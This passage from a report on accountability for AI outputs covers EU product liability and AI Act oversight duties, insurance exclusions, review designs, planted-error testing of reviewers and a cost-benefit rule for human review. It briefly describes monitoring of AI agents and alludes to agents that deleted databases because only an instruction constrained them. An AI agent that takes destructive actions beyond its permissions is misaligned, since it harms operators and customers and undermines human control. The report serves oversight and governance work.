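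Managers can add to the pressure on reviewers by distrusting high approval rates, which may only mean that the system is good. One executive told ITPro that people who approve 99% of an AI's proposals are probably rubber-stamping them. A reviewer who knows her employer thinks this way can lower her rate by rejecting a few good outputs, which protects her job but harms customers. Green reports that European and British guidance has made a similar mistake by treating very frequent agreement as a sign that no human really decided.

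### When the software itself is defective

An injured patient may prefer to sue the company that made the software, particularly if she can't tell whether her doctor was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes this easier. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

The directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The only general exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the causal link once she has shown that it is likely.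 The court may also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce.

For this report's sectors, the directive's most important limit is the kind of damage it covers. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. So a patient could claim if software doubled her dose and she fell and broke a hip as a result. A borrower whose loan application a bank's software wrongly rejected could not claim, nor could a client who lost a case because of an AI-drafted brief. Companies can't claim under the directive either, so a clinic that loses money through its vendor's faulty update has to rely on its contract.

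A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a wrong output doesn't prove a defect by itself. A manufacturer may argue that nobody could expect a language model to be right every time. The directive also says that information as such is not a product, so lawyers can dispute whether it covers harm caused by a chatbot's bad advice. Courts haven't settled either question for language models.

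Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can count as its manufacturer. A hospital that retrains a vendor's model on its own records, or connects it to a prescribing system the vendor never tested, may therefore take on the vendor's liability without meaning to.

### Putting a senior manager's name to it

British financial regulation comes closest to holding people accountable for what they control. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most regulated financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. The regulator can fine or ban her if the firm breaks a rule in her area and the regulator can show that she didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position.

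The regime has no special role for AI, but a case about ordinary software shows how it could apply. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and shut many of them out. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the largest British financial firms, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not done enough to ensure that the bank properly managed the system's supplier and got adequate assurance of readiness. A manager who launches an AI agent because the vendor says it is ready would be in much the same position.

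This reverses the moral crumple zone, because it holds responsible Abarca, who could have delayed the launch, rather than the staff who answered customers' calls, who could not. However, the regime does not penalise a manager who took reasonable steps, even if customers suffered badly, and fining a manager compensates nobody. It also works only if the statement of responsibilities matches what the manager has the power to do. If a head of risk signs for an agent that only the head of technology can switch off, the head of risk becomes another crumple zone.

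### What the EU requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the "deployer" that uses it. High-risk uses include judging whether people qualify for credit and pricing their life or health insurance. They also include helping a judge apply the law, but generally not drafting documents for a private law firm. The Act doesn't apply to purely military systems.

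Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system.

Article 26 requires the operator to follow the supplier's instructions and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The operator must monitor the system, suspend its use if the system appears to create a serious risk, and report serious incidents. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. In the listed high-risk uses, it must also tell people that it is using the system to make or help make decisions about them.

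The words "authority and support" are the most useful part. A bank that gives an underwriter twenty seconds per file, or marks her down for disagreeing with the model, would struggle to show that she had either. Article 14 is weaker, because a reviewer can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it. Every doctor in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on evaluating AI critically, and Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate, so a supplier can provide a stop button and an operator can appoint a trained reviewer without either knowing how many errors she catches.

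The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The European Commission has also withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for injured people to prove fault. Medsker and Virmani see the two decisions as a retreat just as firms are deploying agents fastest. The new product liability rules fill part of the gap for physical injuries, but people who suffer a financial loss still depend mainly on ordinary national law.

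### What contracts and insurance can shift

Contracts determine which of the businesses involved ends up paying. Software vendors commonly do not guarantee the accuracy of AI output, and they cap their liability at the fees a customer paid over the previous year. Suppose a clinic pays $60,000 a year for a prescription-renewal system, and a wrong dose leads to a $2 million settlement. Under such a cap, the clinic can recover at most $60,000 from the vendor, even if a faulty update caused the whole loss. The clinic could negotiate a higher cap for injuries, or an indemnity, which is a promise to repay what the clinic has to pay others. But a small start-up may not have enough money to honor an indemnity.

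Insurance may cover harm caused by an AI assistant, but operators can no longer assume that their existing policy does. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI from general liability policies, and insurers can use them from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and directors' policies that applies to almost any claim connected with the use of AI. These exclusions take effect only if an insurer adds them to a policy, so one clinic may be covered while another using the same software is not.

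Other insurers sell the missing cover separately. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* reports that since May 2025 Lloyd's of London has offered policies, through the start-up Armilla, that cover claims by customers or third parties harmed when an AI product underperforms. A founder should ask any insurer whether the policy covers an output that no professional saw before it took effect. Doctronic bought malpractice cover for its system, but a policy written only for doctors' mistakes may not pay out if no doctor made a mistake.

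Some liability stays with the operator or the manufacturer whatever the customer signs. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. In English law, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Terms that limit liability for financial loss are more likely to be enforceable, depending on the country and on whether the customer is a consumer. Air Canada tried to rely on its terms but lost that argument because it never showed them to the tribunal, so the tribunal didn't decide whether they would have protected the airline.

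Regulatory duties also remain with the operator. A bank can sometimes make a vendor repay a fine, but the bank is still the regulated firm. The German court held Aesthetify responsible even though a contractor had programmed the chatbot. A vendor's indemnity won't restore a doctor's suspended licence. If only the vendor holds the logs, the operator may be unable to find the patients it has to contact, so it needs a contractual right to those records before anything goes wrong.

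## Which review arrangements keep a person accountable

If an operator stays liable whatever its vendor promises, it needs reviewers who can stop a wrong output. It is fair to hold a reviewer accountable for an output if she has the information that would reveal an error, the competence to recognise it, enough time to check, the authority to reject the output, and a reason to care whether it is right.

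### What an approval button leaves out

Gaube and colleagues set out similar conditions in their framework for human oversight. To notice a problem, the overseer must have the relevant evidence, pick it out from everything else on the screen, and interpret it correctly. To act on it, she needs permission, skill and willingness, and acting must be practical at the time. If every rejection means forty minutes of paperwork, she will reject few outputs, even though the rules let her reject them all.

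A reviewer can be held responsible for decisions she is in no position to check. Suppose a company pays a doctor for each prescription renewal she approves and puts her name on every order. Her screen shows the drug and the dose, but not the kidney test result that would show the dose is dangerous. She is a dermatologist who last managed blood pressure as a trainee, and she has 90 renewals to clear in an hour, or 40 seconds each. If she rejects one, a manager can send it anyway, and nobody tells her what happens to the patients.

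Meeting some of these conditions may not be enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced work with a hidden defect. Those who missed a defect were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on AI systems that write up consultations, describes a similar problem for doctors, who answer for notes they did not fully write and have to detect omissions and shifts of emphasis that the text may not reveal.

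The operator also has to decide what the reviewer is for. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three purposes: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and working with it to achieve better results than either could alone. A clinician who may have to take over needs regular practice doing the work unaided, while one who only catches errors most needs the original evidence beside each output.

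### Eight arrangements compared

Operators can change the review in several ways, but there is little good evidence about which work. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research in the field is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a survey of medical reviews, describes a 2026 meta-analysis of clinicians working with language models. The meta-analysis produced estimates too imprecise to predict whether pairing clinicians with models would help in a new setting.

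| Arrangement | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | The reviewer adopts the AI's answer | Reviewer time | Mixed, with no clear gain |
| Second reviewer | One person misses an error | More staff time and more false overrides | Suggestive for AI reviewers, thin for people |
| Warnings on doubtful cases | The reviewer gives every output the same brief look | Alert fatigue and less care with unmarked cases | One promising trial |
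| Escalation by uncertainty | There are too many outputs to review | Confident errors pass | Thin |
| Separating proposal from release | The agent acts before anyone agrees | Slower service | Incidents, not trials |
| Delay before release | People find errors too late to undo them | Customers wait | Incidents, not trials |
| Workload cap | Reviewers are tired or rushed | More staff or fewer outputs | Established at airports, thin for AI outputs |
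| Named owner who can suspend the system | Nobody acts on a pattern of errors | Lost service during a suspension | Mostly argument and incidents |

Asking reviewers to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer is meant to keep that answer from influencing theirs. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between doctors who answered before GPT-4 and those who answered after it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, judging first slowed diagnosis without improving physicians' oversight. Judging first may still help them keep their skills, but that is a weak reason to require it for every output. Requiring it for a sample is easier to justify, because the independent answers also show how often the system and the reviewer make mistakes.

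A second reviewer helps only by catching errors the first one misses, and may also block correct outputs. If either reviewer can block an output and each wrongly blocks 1% of correct ones, together they can block up to 2%. The second reviewer also has to work without seeing the first one's verdict, as *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* suggests for clinical evaluations.

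Software can act as the second reviewer. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the systems might also have raised hundreds of wrong objections that a person would have to check and dismiss.

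With two reviewers, each may assume that the other has done the checking. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk between two designated overseers when they applied their framework to a hiring system. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an American case in which invented citations got past both the lawyer who filed them and the trial court, which relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated. An operator can reduce the risk by giving each reviewer a different question, such as whether the cited cases exist or whether they support the argument, and by naming which reviewer releases the document.

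With warnings, the reviewer still checks every output, but the warnings show her where to look more closely. In the trial with ChatGPT-5.1, doctors did better with colour-coded ratings, though they also saw a general accuracy figure. *A testable framework* recommends setting an alert budget before launch, such as a maximum number of alerts per clinician per shift, and redesigning the alerts if they become more frequent without leading to more action.

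Escalation saves more time than a warning because people review only the escalated outputs, and the rest take effect unseen. The danger is that the system may be confident in a wrong output and not escalate it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* therefore stresses checking whether the system escalates the right cases, which means reading some that it didn't escalate. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* adds that a system should abstain on inputs it can't support. People also need time to review the escalated cases. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of the company's own agents at work each week, and people review about 50 of them.

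An operator can separate proposing from releasing by denying the agent the credentials to release anything. The agent might draft a contract amendment, but only a person can send it. According to Mondaq, Sagar Shah of McKinsey told a London conference in September 2026 that the agent in this arrangement prepares the work but takes no binding action without sign-off. The two deleted databases show why a technical barrier is better than an instruction. But the barrier only guarantees that a person acts, and that person may still approve the work without reading it. A delay before release likewise helps only if someone checks the output before the time runs out.

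Airport security has long used workload caps. Under EU rules quoted in CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, screeners should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes without a break, then spend at least ten minutes away from them. Reading a loan file is different from searching an image, so a bank shouldn't copy these numbers. It can work out its own cap from the time a proper check takes. If a check takes five minutes and a reviewer can concentrate for four hours a day, she can check 48 outputs a day. A system that produces 200 a day then needs five reviewers, or has to produce fewer.

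None of these arrangements helps much if the same fault affects hundreds of outputs and each reviewer sees only two. Someone has to monitor the outputs as a whole and be able to stop the system. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a radiologist corrects a single report, while a clinical lead suspends the AI for the affected conditions and reports the fault to the vendor. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, says overseers need both the authority and the technical means to deactivate a system. An owner who has to ask the engineering department to turn it off lacks both if the engineers can refuse.

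### Measuring what reviewers catch

An operator can measure reviewers' accuracy by mixing outputs it knows to be wrong, and others it knows to be right, into their ordinary work. Airports have long done the first half of this, using software that projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these images, seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added one to the X-rays of about 2.9% of bags.

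Buser and colleagues compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who found more of the planted images were also more likely to find the real items, which is good evidence that planting measures a useful skill. But overall, the screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images. A clinic whose doctors catch 80% of planted errors should therefore expect them to catch a smaller share of real ones.

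Scoring a reviewer fairly takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough for a first comparison between people, provided the images were hard enough. When a score can affect someone's job, statisticians recommend a more reliable measure, which required 214 images on average. The figures for AI outputs will differ, but small tests are always imprecise. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could be from 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range is 50% to 70%. If planted errors make up 3% of her workload, she would have to review about 3,300 outputs to see 100 of them, which would take four months at 40 a day. A small clinic would do better to pool its reviewers' results and measure the team.

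To calculate the false override rate, the operator also needs outputs that independent experts have confirmed are correct. The airport study couldn't measure false alarms, because screeners also rejected many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids. Estimating the false override rate takes even more cases, because one wrong rejection in 100 correct outputs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

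Planting errors to test reviewers changes how they review. People miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, according to research summarised in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, which compares search tasks where 2% and 50% of images contain a target. If 0.5% of a clinic's renewals are wrong and the clinic plants errors in another 3%, a doctor will see an error in about one in 29 renewals instead of one in 200. She will probably catch a larger share of errors but may also override more correct renewals, and both rates will change once the planting stops.

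The log should show what the reviewer examined as well as what she approved. For a prescription, it should record which test results she opened, how long she spent, and what she changed and why. If she never opened a result, she can't have checked it, though opening it doesn't prove that she read it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that the hospital can count how often the AI led clinicians to change a right decision to a wrong one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies also log how much AI helped with the review, how severe each defect was and how long it took to find.

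### Objections to planted errors in live work

The most serious objection is that a planted error might escape the test. At an airport, the planted gun exists only on the screen, and the screener sees the bag again without it once she has responded. A planted wrong dose, however, could reach a pharmacy if the software that should block it failed. The clinic can attach the error to a fictitious patient whose orders no pharmacy will accept, and delete the record afterwards. In trading, even a small test order would be real if it reached the exchange, which would be hard to justify for a staff test. A broker can instead replay a past day's orders on a separate system, though traders who know that no money is at stake may behave differently.

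Staff may also learn to recognise planted errors. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images, and 34% looked artificial or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray but 8% when it placed the threat in a bag, so careful design helps a good deal. An operator can reuse errors its own system has made, with the names and dates changed. The test should include omissions, which are the hardest errors to catch and the easiest to leave out.

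Some reviewers will object to being deceived at work. The airport's screeners knew that the software was testing them, though not when, and a hospital can give its reviewers the same notice. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that, under EU-based rules, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. Retraining seems fairer than a fine, particularly when a low score may be partly bad luck.

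Planted errors also take time from real patients. At four minutes each, 100 of them take up nearly seven hours of a doctor's time. If patients are waiting for urgent care, the hospital should run the test outside clinic hours and accept a less realistic result. For routine renewals, finding out whether the review works is well worth seven hours spread over four months.

### When a review is worth its cost

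Once an operator has measured its reviewers, it can estimate whether reviewing every output is worth the money. It should review each one when

*e*·*c*·*L* > *r* + (1 − *e*)·*f*·*M*

Here *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the catch rate, *L* the loss from an error that takes effect, *r* the cost of a review, *f* the false override rate and *M* the loss from a wrong override. The left side is the average loss that a review prevents per output. The right side is the cost of the reviewer's time plus the average loss she causes by overriding correct outputs.

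Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors and wrongly override 1% of correct outputs. A review costs $3 and a wrong override costs $50.

| | Loss prevented per output | Cost per output | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of outputs wrong, $500 lost per error | $6.00 | $3.49 | $2.51 gained |
| 0.2% wrong, $500 lost per error | $0.60 | $3.50 | $2.90 lost |
| 0.2% wrong, $50,000 lost per error | $60.00 | $3.50 | $56.50 gained |

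If each error costs $500, the review pays for itself when more than about 1.2% of outputs are wrong. That is close to error rates reported in practice. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries that found hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%.

The result depends heavily on the catch rate, which few operators have measured. In the first row of the table, the review costs more than it saves if reviewers catch less than 35% of errors. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions. At that rate, the review would prevent $2 of loss for every $3.49 it cost.

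An operator should apply the rule separately to each group of outputs. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a warning system marks 100 outputs that include seven of the errors. Reviewing all 1,000 would lose money. But reviewing the marked outputs would prevent $21 of loss for each $3.47 spent, while reviewing the other 900 would prevent only $1 for each $3.50. The operator should review the marked outputs beforehand and audit a sample of the rest.

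When an operator decides how much of the AI's work to review, its estimate of the loss from each error has to include what customers and patients lose. Otherwise the operator will review too little whenever somebody else bears the harm.

Even with that correction, the rule is a poor guide to irreversible harms. An average lets small savings on many outputs offset one death, even though the person who dies gets none of them. The numbers also become guesswork. Suppose an operator values a death at $10 million and believes that one output in 3 million would kill someone. A review would then prevent $2 of loss, less than it costs. If the true rate were one in 300,000, a review would prevent $20 of loss, but the operator would need about 900,000 cases without a death to rule that rate out.

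Unlawful outputs don't belong in the calculation either. If the law requires a clinician to decide whether to refuse care, an insurer can't comply by showing that its software's refusals cause little harm on average.

For both kinds of harm, adding a reviewer may not be enough, because a reviewer who catches 60% of errors still misses 40%. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking finished outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise agents while they work. Supervision could help where there is time to intervene, but Knight Capital's staff watched the firm's losses grow without finding the cause. Denying the agent permission to take the action at all is usually safer.

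### How much of an agent's cost is review

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running a bank's customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, make up 20 to 25%. McKinsey gives no sample or method for these figures, but we can roughly check them against some of its other numbers.

In one of McKinsey's examples, using an agent to bring in 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and bringing in 5,000 costs $15,000 to $20,000, so each extra customer costs about $2. If 70 to 75% of that pays for oversight, the bank spends about $1.45 per customer on it. McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of such cases, which gives $7 to $15 per reviewed case. That would buy 7 to 15 minutes from someone who costs $60 an hour, so the estimate is at least plausible. However, this calculation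 combines figures for two different banking tasks and doesn't confirm either.

The percentage is oversight's share of variable costs, which exclude fixed costs such as cloud computing and the data scientists who maintain the agent. In the same example, variable costs are between a third and a half of the total for 2,500 customers, so oversight would be roughly 23 to 38% of the full running cost. Oversight's share of variable costs can also rise without any extra checking. If token prices halved, a 75% share would become about 86%.

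A large share doesn't show that a bank reviews too much. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB repeats McKinsey's figure and argues that a bank should be able to name the risk each human checkpoint reduces. He accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. The cost per case is more useful than the percentage. In the decision table's first example, reviews costing $10 each would lose money because each prevents only $6 of loss.

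### A claims firm divides up authority

Suppose a start-up handles travel insurance claims for an insurer. It receives 300 claims a day and uses an AI agent to read receipts, medical letters and airline notices. The founders divide the agent's outputs into four kinds.

| Output | Owner | Limit on the agent | Review before it takes effect | Audit | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for missing documents | Head of customer service | Approved wording, with nothing about whether the policy covers the claim | None | 50 random messages a week | One message that misstates a deadline or a customer's rights |
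| Full payments up to $500 | Head of claims | $500 per claim and $60,000 a day | Escalated cases only; the rest wait 24 hours | Ten random payments a day, within the 24 hours | One payment to the wrong person, or six errors in 100 audited payments |
| Full payments over $500 | Head of claims | May propose a payment but has no access to the bank account | An adjuster checks the file and releases the money, with at most 15 files a day | 100 planted errors a quarter across the team | Team catch rate below 60% |
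| Full or partial refusals | Chief executive | Gathers evidence but makes no recommendation | An adjuster decides and signs the reasons | A second adjuster decides 30 random cases a month again, without seeing the first decision | Two refusals in a month that the second adjuster would have paid |

The agent may pay a small claim itself, but only in full. If it assesses a $450 claim at $300, that is a partial refusal, and an adjuster decides. Otherwise the agent could deny customers part of their claims without anyone having considered their cases.

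The founders applied the decision rule to payments. They assumed that 2% of the agent's outputs are wrong, that adjusters catch 60% of errors, and that the false override figures are the same as before. A wrong small payment loses $150 on average, so a $3 review would prevent only $1.80 of loss. A wrong large payment loses $2,000, so a 20-minute review costing $20 would prevent $24 of loss. That margin is narrow, and reviewing large payments stops being worthwhile if the catch rate falls below about 51%. The founders set the stopping rule at 60% rather than 51% because a catch rate measured with 100 planted errors can easily be ten points out. If the team's measured rate falls below 60%, adjusters assess large claims without the agent's proposals until the head of claims has found out why.

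The insurer didn't apply the rule to refusals. A customer stranded with a hospital bill is owed a decision by someone who can explain and change it, so the refusal letter names the adjuster. If the second adjuster disagrees with two refusals in a month, the chief executive has that month's other refusals reopened.

Each owner can switch off her part of the system without asking the engineers. On an ordinary day, seven adjusters spend about 35 hours on the daily audit and about 30 large payments, 30 refusals and 24 escalated small claims. If the head of claims stopped the small payments, adjusters would have to assess another 216 claims a day by hand, which at ten minutes each would take 36 hours and require seven more adjusters. The founders therefore arranged in advance to borrow adjusters from the insurer, so that the head of claims would not have to choose between paying claims she no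 longer trusts and leaving customers unpaid.
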